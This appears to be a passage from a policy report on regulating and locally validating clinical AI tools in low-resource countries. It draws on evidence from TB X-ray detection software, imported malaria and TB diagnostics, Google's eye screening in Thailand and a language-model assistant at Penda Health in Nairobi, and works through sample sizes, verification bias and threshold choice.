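In *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues (2021) found that HIV status did not change CAD4TB's performance in rural KwaZulu-Natal. All 12 products that Qin and colleagues tested did somewhat worse in people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They suggest this could be a sign that the algorithms have improved. Their sample included only 65 people with both TB and HIV, though, so a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about seven points, and the study could easily have missed a real difference. Scott and colleagues found a clear gap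 with the same version of CAD4TB and more than twice as many such patients.

Worodria and colleagues found that setting thresholds for particular groups improved accuracy in general, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had previously had TB.

People with HIV are also more likely to die of TB, so a regulator should assume a product is less sensitive in this group until its maker shows otherwise. *Beyond overall accuracy* notes that WHO recommends immediate sputum and urine tests for people with HIV who have signs of TB or advanced HIV disease. The regulator can state in the registration that a low score from the product must not delay those tests.

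Better software may still miss some early TB. Fehr and colleagues found that 79% of the people with confirmed TB in their rural district had no symptoms, and that expert radiologists had read the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with confirmed TB as normal. A program that flagged only the X-rays those radiologists read as abnormal could detect at most 81% of the cases. In Lusaka, InferRead flagged only eight of the 13 TB patients without symptoms, but that is far too few patients for a reliable figure.

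### Where the developer is based

A locally developed program is not necessarily accurate on local patients. *Artificial intelligence*, an article on TB screening among vulnerable groups in Romania, reports that the Romanian product Xvision had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 91.6% there. In the South African sample, its specificity was 69.6% at a similar sensitivity, though the two studies may have confirmed TB differently, which could explain part of the gap. But the South African product RADIFY did worst of all 12 products in South Africa, with a specificity of 32.5% at a sensitivity of 82.6%. Regulators still need to see results for a local product, even though its developer may have better access to local images.

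### Other kinds of imaging

Chest X-ray tools for other diseases also differ widely in accuracy when tested on the same patients. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* covers a comparison of products from seven manufacturers on 5,235 X-rays from one British centre. The patients were 79% white, and only 1.4% of them (about 73 people) had confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray. Even a product that did well there would need another test before a regulator could assume the same accuracy in, say, Lusaka, where TB scars are much more common and can hide a tumour or look like one.

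Tools for eyes, skin and breasts raise the same question, but the differences that matter are probably not the same as for TB. A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs has to work across different skin colours and cameras. A cataract can blur the retinal image used to screen for diabetic eye disease. Breast density affects how easy a tumour is to see on a mammogram. It varies with age, and countries invite women for screening at different ages. The TB studies cannot show how large any of these effects are, but they suggest that a regulator should ask for results in the groups where a disease is hardest to see, as well as an overall figure.

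### Evidence that accuracy does carry over

Accuracy sometimes carries over to local patients. Crowder and colleagues analysed X-rays from 1,392 adults in India, the Philippines, South Africa, Uganda and Vietnam. CAD4TB reached 70.3% specificity at 90% sensitivity, just above WHO's target, although the countries differed widely. The share of participants with TB ranged from 9% in India and the Philippines to 38% in Vietnam. Worodria and colleagues found that three products met the target in seven countries.

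This is good evidence that the best products can work across continents in adults with a long cough. But the two studies drew on the same research network and the same five countries, so they do not confirm each other independently. In both, the researchers also chose the threshold after seeing the results. A clinic cannot do that, so accuracy there would probably be somewhat lower even with similar patients.

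An average can also hide a poor result in one country. Crowder and colleagues combined CAD4TB with a blood test that measures the immune response to TB, and the combination detected 90% of cases overall. With the same cut-offs in every country, it detected all the cases in India but only 18 of the 29 in the Philippines. The number of Filipino patients is small, but a programme in Manila that relied on the average could miss more than a third of its cases.

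Human readers also do worse with difficult patients. In the South African communities, expert readers who looked for any abnormality detected 85.6% of TB cases with a specificity of 49.8%. At about the same sensitivity, CAD4TB's specificity was 54.1%. Part of the software's apparent failure is therefore a limit of chest X-rays. A regulator should compare the software with what local clinics would otherwise use.

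### When transfer is a reasonable assumption

A regulator can reasonably assume that accuracy will carry over when the people in the test resemble those its clinics will screen in symptoms, HIV status, previous TB, age and other lung diseases, the factors that have changed accuracy so far. The images should also come from similar equipment, and the programme needs a way to set its own threshold. The table applies these criteria to four possible uses.

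| Planned use | Closest evidence | Is it reasonable to assume transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, qXR or Lunit for adults with a long cough at clinics in Vietnam | The seven-country study, which included such patients | Yes, once the programme has set its own threshold |
| The same products at an HIV clinic in Zambia | The seven-country study, in which 13% had HIV, and smaller Zambian studies of other products | No, because the software would probably miss more patients |
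| CAD4TB for door-to-door screening in South Africa | Scott and colleagues | The local results are already available, and they rule out the maker's threshold |
| qXR for former gold miners | Nine of ten people with silicosis flagged | No, because there would probably be many false alarms |

How much evidence a regulator should demand also depends on what happens to people with low scores. If a clinic sends them home, any loss of sensitivity means more people with TB go untreated. If the clinic tests everyone who has symptoms anyway and uses the software only to find additional cases among the rest, a badly chosen threshold wastes laboratory tests or finds fewer extra patients, but nobody loses a test they would otherwise have had. A regulator with little local evidence could therefore approve the software for finding additional cases first, and hold back approval for ruling out TB until someone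 has tested it on local patients.

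## Imported diagnostic tests and AI tools in everyday use

Software that reads local X-rays accurately can still fail in a clinic if staff lack a working machine, a usable image, a reason to trust the result or somewhere to send the patient. Countries with weak oversight have used imported non-AI diagnostics for decades, and their experience shows which problems a foreign assessment catches.

### Blood tests for tuberculosis

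In the 2000s, companies sold dozens of blood tests for TB in developing countries. Most looked for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system makes in response to an infection. The tests appealed to clinics because some needed no laboratory and none needed sputum. But antibody responses vary between patients, and other organisms can trigger them, so the tests missed some TB cases and gave positive results for some people who didn't have the disease.

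In July 2011, WHO (2011) urged countries to ban commercial blood tests for active TB after reviewing 94 studies. It estimated that clinics used more than a million of these tests a year and that many patients paid up to US$30 for one. Most of the tests came from Europe and North America, but no recognised regulator had approved them.

Around the same time, TB experts in 17 of the 22 countries with the most TB told researchers that the tests were on sale there, though none of the 17 had a policy recommending them. In 11 countries, doctors had started TB treatment based on the results. The experts estimated that 1.5 million tests a year were sold in India alone, so WHO's global figure was probably too low.

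Academic researchers found the problem well before any regulator acted. *Commercial Serological Antibody Detection Tests for the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis* had reviewed 68 studies by 2007, four years before WHO's advice. India banned the tests in 2012, according to *Initiative for Promoting Affordable and Quality Tuberculosis Tests (IPAQT)*. In China, *Diagnostic performance and problem analysis of commercial tuberculosis antibody detection kits* still described antibody testing as an important aid to diagnosis several years later.

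Reliance would have prevented most of this harm. A country that admitted only tests approved by a recognised regulator would have kept all of these tests out, without employing anyone who could evaluate a blood test. But it would have needed a law covering diagnostics and the means to enforce it in private clinics, where most of the testing took place. In 12 of the 17 countries, the experts described their regulator as weak.

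### How WHO and FIND tested malaria tests

Malaria rapid tests also reached largely unregulated markets in the early 1990s. A health worker puts a drop of blood on a strip, and a coloured line appears if the blood contains a protein from the malaria parasite. The method works, but quality varied widely between brands.

Between 2008 and 2018, WHO compared brands on a common set of stored blood samples, working with FIND, the foundation that later tested TB detection software. Cunningham, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *A review of the WHO malaria rapid diagnostic test product testing programme*, count 332 submissions covering 227 different products. The main measure was strict. The laboratory ran four strips on each sample, two from each of two production lots, and a brand got credit for the sample only if all four were positive. If each strip detects a sample with probability p, independently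 of the others, then:

share of samples detected = p⁴

From 2012, WHO required malaria rapid tests to detect at least 75% of samples with 200 parasites per microlitre of blood, counting a sample as detected only if all four strips used on it were positive. If strips miss samples independently, each would need to detect about 93% of them for the brand to reach 75%, so a brand whose strips each missed 10% would fail.

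The share of products that met all of WHO's criteria rose from 27% in the first round to 79% in the last. Part of the rise probably came from weak products dropping out, since makers resubmitted only 19 of the 98 products due for compulsory retesting. But the products that makers chose to resubmit did improve. WHO published every brand's results and based its buying criteria on them, which gave makers a reason to improve their products.

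A good brand can still produce a faulty lot, so WHO and FIND also tested individual lots. *Keep the quality high* (Incardona, Bell and colleagues, 2020) reports that laboratories checked 6,056 lots from 2007 to 2017, representing about 1.6 billion tests, and failed 69. Of these, 26 failed on arrival, which kept more than seven million poor tests from patients. Most of the others failed after long storage, often because the liquid that carries blood along the strip had partly evaporated. That fault affected five products from three manufacturers on WHO's prequalification list.

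Checking a lot cost about US$255, or less than a tenth of a cent per test for an average lot of some 283,000 tests. In a 2014 survey, 11 of 35 manufacturers said lot testing had led them to improve their own quality checks. Even so, the Global Fund stopped requiring the service in 2017 and asked countries to arrange their own monitoring, which Incardona and colleagues considered unrealistic for most of them.

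### When the parasite changes

Some malaria tests fail even when the product has no defect. In Eritrea, health workers repeatedly complained of negative results in patients who clearly had malaria. *Rapid diagnostic tests failing to detect Plasmodium falciparum infections in Eritrea* describes how investigators tried 15 lots of tests on blood from patients with malaria they had confirmed by microscopy. Of 50 samples containing *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, only ten were positive on every lot tried.

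Lot testing ruled out a manufacturing fault. Many of the malaria parasites had lost the gene for HRP2, the protein that most of these tests detect. WHO (2026) says that tests missed up to 80% of cases in countries in the Horn of Africa. In April it prequalified three tests that look for a different protein, and it advises countries to switch once gene loss causes tests to miss more than 5% of cases.

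No reference authority could have foreseen this problem from the product's file, because the tests did what their makers claimed. A national regulator could find it only by listening to health workers and then sending samples to a laboratory. The shared laboratories helped here too, because a small agency would have struggled to tell whether the cause was a bad lot of tests or a change in the parasite.

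### A prequalified test that failed in Myanmar

In 2022, community health workers in a remote part of western Myanmar began to doubt an Abbott malaria test that they had used for years without major complaints. The test was on WHO's prequalification list. *The underperforming Abbott-Bioline Malaria Ag P.f/P.v rapid diagnostic test* (Thein, Soe and colleagues, 2025) relays the workers' reports of feverish patients who tested negative for days before testing positive. Five young children reportedly died of malaria after repeated negative results. Armed conflict stopped a team with microscopes from reaching the area in 2023.

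In August 2024, a research unit on the Thai border sent WHO and Abbott evidence that the malaria test missed most cases. Abbott disputed that the test underperformed when stored and used properly. *Malaria rapid diagnostic test not fit for purpose* reports that WHO published a notice on 31 March 2025, about seven months after receiving the evidence. The notice (WHO, 2025) covered faint lines on several products and warned that even tests that meet WHO's criteria can give false negatives.

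Thein and colleagues' organisation responded to an outbreak in north-west Myanmar in December 2024. The Abbott test was the only one that the donor supplied and the authorities had approved, so the team also took blood for microscopy from the 187 villagers with fever. Microscopists found *Plasmodium vivax*, another malaria parasite, in 46 of them. The Abbott test detected 11 of these infections, a sensitivity of 24%. Sensitivity was 39% among the 28 patients with at least 200 parasites per microlitre, the level that WHO expects a test to detect.

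Abbott and WHO had suggested that health workers might be overlooking faint lines, so the team photographed the strips and measured the colour with image software. The software also found no line on the strips of the 17 patients above WHO's level whose tests health workers had read as negative.

A later study, *Field and laboratory evaluation of Abbott-Bioline™ Malaria Ag Pf/Pv RDT performance* (Fenomanana, Ravoavy and colleagues, 2026), evaluated four lots that had detected only 18% of falciparum cases on the Thai-Myanmar border. At a health centre in Madagascar, however, the same lots detected 99.1% of the cases that microscopy confirmed.

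Fenomanana and colleagues think the patients in Madagascar were easier to diagnose because they had more parasites in their blood, typically about 10,000 per microlitre. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests in the border study also missed infections with as many as 75,360 parasites per microlitre, far above the level at which all four lots worked in a French laboratory. Storage could also explain the difference, but the border researchers ruled it out as a cause of their own results.

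Myanmar's authorities had approved a test that WHO had assessed, as good reliance practice recommends, but this did not prevent the failure. A regulator seeking reassurance from a field study could have found an excellent one from Madagascar.

### What inspectors see and laboratories miss

Reliance worked better in WHO's handling of another manufacturer, Meril Diagnostics, which makes malaria and HIV tests. In October 2025, WHO inspectors found critical faults in quality management at two of Meril's Indian factories. WHO issued a notice of concern in December and took the products off its list in January 2026, according to Zimbabwe Now's *WHO flags safety concerns over HIV malaria test kits*. A laboratory in the Philippines had checked 29 lots of Meril's malaria tests over the previous year, and all had passed.

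Few small regulators could have sent their own inspectors to India, but those that followed WHO's notices learned of a risk that testing the product had not revealed. WHO (2026) left them to decide whether to keep using the tests and said that it was not responsible for those decisions. The decision required knowledge of local stocks, because a country with no other malaria test in its warehouses had to choose between a possibly faulty test and none at all.

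### Equipment that does not run

Clinical AI also depends on working hospital equipment. Inventories taken between 1986 and 2010 covered about 112,000 pieces of equipment, nearly all of it in developing countries, where 38% of the items were out of service. Among the common types, X-ray machines had the highest out-of-service rate, at 47%. The main causes were a lack of training, poor equipment management, and unreliable infrastructure.

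Some widely quoted figures are much worse. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* repeats the claim that only 10% to 30% of donated equipment ever becomes operational. The inventories do not support that claim, but they rely on hospitals' own records and may leave out broken machines that nobody registered.

Donation is only part of the problem. Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin (2018), in *Problems with systems of medical equipment provision*, surveyed 3,421 items in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. Donated equipment was more likely than other equipment to be out of service in its first year, but after five or six years purchased equipment was the more likely to be. Loaned equipment had the best record, perhaps because the owner still has an interest in it. Service contracts made a clear difference only for the most complex machines.

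More recent reports describe similar problems. *The availability and functionality of medical equipment* found that almost 26% of equipment in specialised hospitals in Ethiopia's Amhara region did not work. In *A framework for the management of donated medical devices*, a laboratory technician in Ghana said that a donated blood analyser stood idle because nobody knew how to operate it. *Visible expansion, fragile effective coverage* reports that broken eye-care machines in Sierra Leone could stay out of use for months while hospitals waited for a technician from the capital.

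A foreign approval would have prevented very little of this. The analyser in Ghana may have met every standard in the country where it was made. A regulator or ministry can ask donors different questions, such as who will train the staff, who will pay for spare parts, and whether the machine suits the local power supply. For TB detection software, an annual licence could work somewhat like a loan, since the company loses income if the clinic stops using the product. But the clinic can't use the software if its X-ray machine breaks.

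### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, but early treatment can often save their sight. Google developed software that looks for the disease in photographs of the eye. In Thailand, nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and usually waited weeks for a specialist to read the images, so software that gave immediate results was appealing.

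Google researchers Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the system rejected about a fifth of the eye photographs as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Nurses had to retake some photographs that had looked good enough to them. Images went to a remote server, so a slow connection held up the queue. If the system could not grade an eye, the patient had to see a specialist, possibly far away. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected needless journeys.

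The software could be accurate and still cause these problems. A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), used it during Thailand's national screening programme. The software detected sight-threatening disease with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for specialists reading the same patients' images. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study. However, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the software's quality check rejected between 8% and 39% of images.

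The table shows what such a range could mean for a clinic that sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. It assumes that the software has the sensitivity and specificity given above on the images it accepts, and that the rejection rates for images also apply to patients.

| Per 1,000 people screened | 8% rejected | 39% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People with disease whom the software flags | 84 | 56 |
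| People with disease whom it wrongly clears | 8 | 5 |
| People with disease who get no result | 8 | 39 |
| Total referrals if everyone without a result also sees a specialist | 202 | 471 |

With the higher rejection rate, the clinic either sends almost half of its patients to a specialist or leaves 39 people with serious disease without a result. A regulator who read only the sensitivity and specificity would not see this difference, but could ask the maker for the rejection rate, ideally measured with the cameras and in the rooms that local clinics use.

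### TB detection software at work

People who have run TB detection software in nine high-burden countries describe similar constraints. Cloud versions need a fast, stable connection, so they cannot be used in places such as remote parts of Nigeria and some Peruvian prisons. A laptop version works offline but can fall behind when staff take X-rays quickly. Pakistan has still screened more than two million people with networked mobile units, so a cloud system can work on a large scale with planning.

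The software can also speed up care. In India, it cut the time to an X-ray result by 41% at some sites. Nigeria's Adamawa state had two certified public-sector radiologists for about 4.5 million people in 2022, so without the software, X-rays there may not have been read at all.

Faster readings do not necessarily lead to treatment. Evidence on patient outcomes is still limited, but Nguyen and colleagues note that ongoing trials are giving more weight to how soon treatment starts, whether patients complete it, and whether it works.

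A simple calculation shows why accuracy alone may change little. Suppose 100 people with TB come for screening and the software flags 90. If 80% of those give a sputum sample, the laboratory test detects TB in 80% of the samples, and 85% of the people diagnosed start treatment, the programme treats 49 people:

90 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 49

Better software that flagged 95 would raise this to about 52. Keeping the old software but getting 90% of flagged people to give sputum would raise it to about 55. The programme might do that by having a nurse explain how to cough up a sample, or by testing people on the day of their X-ray.

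A reference authority can verify only the first number in this chain. The others depend on transport, staff and laboratory supplies, so if a trial in one country leads to more patients being treated, the same gain may not occur elsewhere.

### Language-model support in Nairobi

The best-known test of a language model in African primary care took place at Penda Health, which runs a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the clinician makes the final decision. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, carried out the test with Penda, so both organisations had an interest in the result.

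*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, by clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 30 of every 100 visits without the tool involved a diagnostic error, about 25 would with it.

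The study found no significant difference in how many patients reported feeling better afterwards. The tool may still have made a difference, which would be hard to detect because most people with minor illnesses recover anyway. If 4% of patients stayed unwell without the tool and 3.5% with it, researchers would need about 22,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need even more because patients of the same clinician tend to get similar care. A rare but serious harm from bad advice would be equally hard to detect.

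Penda was also unusually well prepared. It already had electronic patient records and a quality team. It had first tried reminders based on fixed decision trees, which could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw, and then an earlier language-model assistant. From these tools, the team learned to warn clinicians at key moments without sending them too many alerts. Penda also coached its clinicians to use the new tool, and the researchers considered this support necessary for the results.

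The evidence may therefore not apply to a rural health post with paper records, even in Kenya. Foreign device approval would not have settled the question either, because the FDA has not authorised any generative AI device. A regulator asked about a similar product should find out who will train the staff and change the alerts when clinicians start ignoring them. If nobody will, the regulator has little reason to expect Penda's results.

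### Which failures reliance can prevent

The cases above differ in where the fault lay and in who noticed it.

| Case | Main source of the failure | Who noticed | Would relying on another body have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB blood tests | Product | Academic researchers | Yes, if the country enforced a rule on prior approval |
| Malaria tests with evaporated liquid | Product, after prequalification | Lot-testing laboratories | Only if someone kept testing lots |
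| Malaria tests in Eritrea | Change in the parasite | Health workers, then laboratories | No |
| Abbott's test in Myanmar | Probably the product, but the cause is unclear | Health workers | No |
| Meril's factories | Manufacturer's quality management | WHO inspectors | Partly, because WHO warned other regulators |
| Idle equipment | Setting | Hospital staff | Rarely |
| Rejected eye photographs | Product and setting together | Nurses and researchers | Partly, if the assessor had published rejection rates |

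Reliance works best against products that perform poorly wherever they are used. Its record is mixed for faults that appear after approval, because it then depends on whether the reference authority keeps testing and inspecting, and on how quickly it tells other regulators. Reliance does little about local problems, such as a room that is too bright or a patient who cannot afford the bus to a specialist. A reference authority could have asked about such conditions in general, but it could not have known them for each clinic.

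Eritrea's parasites are the clearest case of a problem that no authority could have seen at the time of approval. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a change in the patients after the regulator had registered the software, such as an influx of former miners with scarred lungs. Local staff would have to notice the change, which may be harder for them than it was for the malaria workers. A child with untreated malaria usually gets worse within days, and a nurse can repeat the test or ask for microscopy. Someone with TB whom the software has cleared may come back months later to a different clinic, where staff may not know that software read the first X-ray.

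## What local validation requires

Local validation means testing a tool on a country's or clinic's own patients before relying on its output. A foreign assessment cannot show how many people with TB the software wrongly clears in a particular place. The only way to find out is to test some of the people it clears. Most of the cost of local validation comes from laboratory tests on people who turn out to be healthy.

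WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit with a model study protocol and an online calculator, gives the most detailed instructions for TB detection software. WHO wrote it for TB programmes that have already decided to use the software and need a threshold. It doesn't cover comparison with human readers, so a regulator that wants to know whether the software performs better than local doctors must have them read the same X-rays. The regulator can ask the company or the TB programme for a study instead of running one itself, but its own staff have to be able to tell whether the study fits the planned use.

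### Fixing the use and the version

Before collecting any images, the study team should write down which software version it is testing, on which X-ray machines, whom the programme will screen and what will happen to people with low scores. WHO lets several clinics share one study if their patients and working conditions are alike. Where these differ, separate studies may be necessary, such as one each for a big-city hospital, a health centre for miners and a rural door-to-door campaign.

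Before seeing the results, the team should also decide the lowest sensitivity it will accept and how many laboratory tests the programme can afford. Otherwise, it may settle for whatever the software achieved.

### Choosing patients and a reference standard

WHO offers two study designs. In a cross-sectional study, staff consecutively enrol everyone the programme would ordinarily screen. Each person has an X-ray and gives one or two sputum samples, whatever the software's score. A case-control study needs far fewer people and can use existing records, but patients in clinic records are usually sicker than the people a screening campaign would find.

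Somwe and colleagues, at a Zambian research centre, reused 1,890 X-rays from an earlier search for TB cases in Lusaka. This gave them 289 patients with TB without recruiting anyone. But 91.5% of the people in the sample had at least one symptom, so the results provide little evidence about a campaign among people who feel well.

The team also needs a reference standard, the result it will treat as the truth about each patient. WHO recommends a molecular test such as Xpert. The choice of standard can change which product looks best. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) tested three products on X-rays of people screened before migrating. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, Lunit came first when the researchers compared the scores with laboratory results, and CAD4TB did when they compared them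 with expert readings.

### The people nobody tests

Most programmes take sputum only from people the software flags, because its purpose is to save tests. Their records therefore contain no laboratory results for the patients the software missed. A study that uses such records will overstate sensitivity, an error called verification bias.

The error can be large. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, used version 3.2 of the qXR software to screen 52,835 people around Kampala, Uganda. For most of the study, staff asked for sputum from anyone who scored at least 0.1. They found TB in 382 of the 7,219 people with a valid test result, but 43,886 people (83% of those screened) scored below 0.1 and were not tested. The software's sensitivity depends on how many of those untested people had TB.

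| Assumed share with TB among people who scored below 0.1 | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 88% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% |

The first row follows from the other two and shows what a study would report if it ignored the untested people. The small difference between 0.1% and 0.3% matters because, among 43,886 people, it means 132 missed patients instead of 44.

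Sung and colleagues chose 0.1% as their main assumption because it fits another Ugandan study in which everyone had a laboratory test. The 0.3% figure is the estimated national prevalence, so using it would mean that people with almost clear X-rays were as likely to have TB as the general population. That is probably too pessimistic, although the team picked neighbourhoods where it expected a lot of TB.

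Leaving out the untested people also makes specificity look lower, as probably happened in the South African survey. At a threshold of 0.5, the Ugandan study's specificity was 94.8% under both assumptions. Counting only people who scored at least 0.1 would have given about 68%.

Untested people can also make the number of TB cases uncertain. In a Lesotho survey described in *Beyond overall accuracy*, estimated TB prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers accounted for people without a test result.

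### How many people a study needs

The earlier formula for the margin of error, turned round, gives the number of patients needed for an expected sensitivity p and an acceptable margin d:

people with the disease = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 138.3, so the study needs 139 people with TB (WHO rounds down to 138). Dividing that number by the prevalence gives the number of people to screen. The table uses WHO's assumed price of US$13 a test and the district laboratory from earlier examples, which can run 50 tests a day.

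| Study design | People with TB | New laboratory tests | Cost of tests | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested, 2% prevalence | 139 | 6,950 | US$90,350 | 139 |
| Everyone tested, 10% prevalence | 139 | 1,390 | US$18,070 | 28 |
| Everyone tested, 10% prevalence, margin of ten points | 35 | 350 | US$4,550 | 7 |
| Stored X-rays with laboratory results | 139, plus 139 without TB | 0 | US$0 | 0 |

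Salaries, transport and an ethics application cost extra, and WHO allows about US$1,000 for the application. In WHO's example, a study with 1,600 participants at two sites takes four months because each site can run only ten tests a day.

A study of only 35 patients with tuberculosis is crude, but it can still catch a problem as serious as CAD4TB's 62% sensitivity at the maker's threshold in South African communities. Software that poor would flag about 22 of the 35, while software with 90% sensitivity would flag 31 or 32, so a regulator would be unlikely to confuse the two. The study is too small to distinguish 85% sensitivity from 92%, and regulators should not use it for that.

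Studies usually need to invite more people than the formula suggests. About 10% of the Ugandans asked for sputum did not provide any, so a study that needs 1,390 results should invite about 1,540 people. The prevalence may also be lower than expected. If it is 1% instead of 2%, screening 6,950 people finds only about 70 patients, and the margin widens to seven points. The team should therefore keep recruiting until it has enough patients, however many people it planned to screen. This can take a long time. The South African studies that Scott and colleagues used had enrolled 20,770 people to find 530 with TB. WHO warns that testing everyone may cost too much where prevalence is below 1%.

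A clinic with many TB patients can avoid most of these tests by testing only a random sample of the people the software clears. In the earlier example of a clinic with 10% prevalence, the software flagged 3,600 of 10,000 people and cleared 6,400, of whom 100 had TB. If staff also tested a random one in ten of the cleared people, these 640 tests would find about ten patients. Each represents ten, so the clinic would estimate that the software missed about 100. The estimate could vary by chance from about 40 to 160, which corresponds to a sensitivity between 85% and 96%. The extra tests would cost about US$8,300.

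The same method does not work in a campaign with 1% prevalence, where the software clears 6,940 people, of whom only ten have TB. Testing one in ten of those cleared would find one patient or none. Such a campaign would do better to use another population's results or pool its own with those of similar campaigns.

The formula also applies to tools that give no score. To check whether a language model gives acceptable advice on 90% of local cases, to within five percentage points, a regulator would need local clinicians to review 139 answers. A review of this size is affordable, but it can't rule out rare dangerous mistakes. If none of the 139 answers is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 2%.

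### Choosing the threshold

Once a programme has scores and laboratory results for the same people, WHO's calculator works out the number of patients missed, the number of tests needed and the cost at every possible threshold. The user enters the size of the population, the prevalence and the price of a test.

A programme can start from the sensitivity it wants or from the number of tests it can afford. The Stop TB Partnership's 2021 guide, *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, illustrates both with results from Bangladesh. If a programme wanted to detect at least 95% of patients, CAD4TB would save 51% of the laboratory tests needed to test everyone, and InferRead would save 41%. If the budget required 75% fewer tests, CAD4TB would detect 79.7% of patients and InferRead 69.3%.

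Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*, studied qXR during a large search for TB cases in the Philippines. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9%, but also increased the share of TB cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Most people below the threshold had no laboratory test, so both figures for missed cases are probably too low. The choice between the two thresholds depends on the laboratory. If it has a backlog of several weeks, some patients will move away before their results arrive, and the higher threshold may lead to more people starting treatment.

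The Manila programme set its threshold from referral rates, so it needed no new laboratory study. Before it introduced CAD4TB, radiologists had read the X-rays of 641 people and sent 35% of them for testing. The programme ran the software on the same X-rays, ranked the scores and found that a threshold of 27 would flag the same share. It started at 25 to miss fewer patients. Referrals were limited because the programme screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take only 30 samples.

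After eight months at a threshold of 28, the programme looked at how many tests it took in each score band to find one patient. The table also includes the Ugandan results.

| Programme and software | Score | People tested | People with TB | Tests per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manila, CAD4TB 7 | 28–31 | 473 | 7 | 68 |
| Manila, CAD4TB 7 | 32–35 | 347 | 12 | 29 |
| Uganda, qXR 3.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 2,166 | 17 | 127 |
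| Uganda, qXR 3.2 | 0.4–0.59 | 919 | 23 | 40 |
| Uganda, qXR 3.2 | 0.9 and above | 1,148 | 272 | 4 |

Manila raised its threshold for computer-aided TB detection to 32. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* estimates that this saved 402 tests and missed seven of 340 patients. That is about 57 tests saved for each patient missed, or roughly US$750 at US$13 a test. The maker's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of the 340 patients, or 26%.

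This method suits small programmes because it uses only the results they already collect. It shows how much the programme gains from testing people just above the threshold, but not how many patients score below it. All 340 patients had scored at least 28. Of the 53 people tested who scored from 24 to 27, one had TB, a slightly higher rate than among those who scored from 28 to 31. There were therefore probably more patients further down the scale, though a single case is very weak evidence.

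A threshold chosen after seeing the results makes the software look more accurate than it will be on new patients. A careful team would therefore choose the threshold with half of its patients and check it on the other half. With 139 patients, this leaves about 70 for the check. Another option is to fix a threshold from earlier research before the study starts.

### Checking subgroups

To get a usable margin of error for a group such as people with HIV, WHO advises treating each group as a separate sample. If 30% of people with TB also have HIV, a clinic where 10% of patients have TB would have to screen about 4,630 people to find 139 who have both. WHO suggests recruiting extra patients from the group, and an HIV clinic could do this much faster.

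A programme that finds a difference between groups may want a separate threshold for each, but the gain can be small. Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which 2% of people had TB, so that the programme would do 50 tests for each patient found. This score was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, because women had less TB and older people had more X-ray abnormalities from other causes. Using four thresholds, by age and sex, raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without adding false alarms. This would find 19 more of every 1,000 people with TB, but busy staff could easily misapply the rule.

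Subgroup results are mainly useful to a regulator for deciding on restrictions, such as the rule that a low score must not delay tests for people with HIV. A rough estimate can justify such a restriction, so even 35 patients may be enough.

### Recording the decision

The regulator's file should allow someone who was not involved to repeat the reasoning. A page or two is enough if it covers:

- the product, version, X-ray machines and intended use, including anyone the decision excludes;
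- how many people with and without TB the study tested, and how it dealt with people whom the software cleared;
- sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, with their margins of error;
- the share of people the programme expects to flag;
- who chose the threshold and why;
- who paid for the study, and what part the maker played in it.

*Beyond overall accuracy* recommends disclosing the maker's role because makers control the score scales and default thresholds. Recording the expected share of flagged people takes little effort and gives staff a figure to compare with later results.

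If the agency decides not to require a study, it should record that decision in the file and name the evidence it relied on instead. Others can then check a claim such as "the seven-country study included patients like ours".

### Whether every country or clinic should validate

In its screening guideline, WHO calls it essential to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population. Its expert panel had seen the same software perform very differently from place to place at the same threshold. Later studies support this, and in Manila the manufacturer's threshold would have missed one patient in four.

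The case against local validation is mostly practical. The Manila researchers consider WHO's toolkit the most rigorous approach but think it may be impractical for some programmes. Validation could also delay diagnoses. The Manila programme found 633 people with TB in about a year, more than 50 a month, so waiting four months for a study could have postponed some 200 diagnoses. That estimate is too high for Manila, where radiologists were already reading X-rays, but it would be realistic where nobody was.

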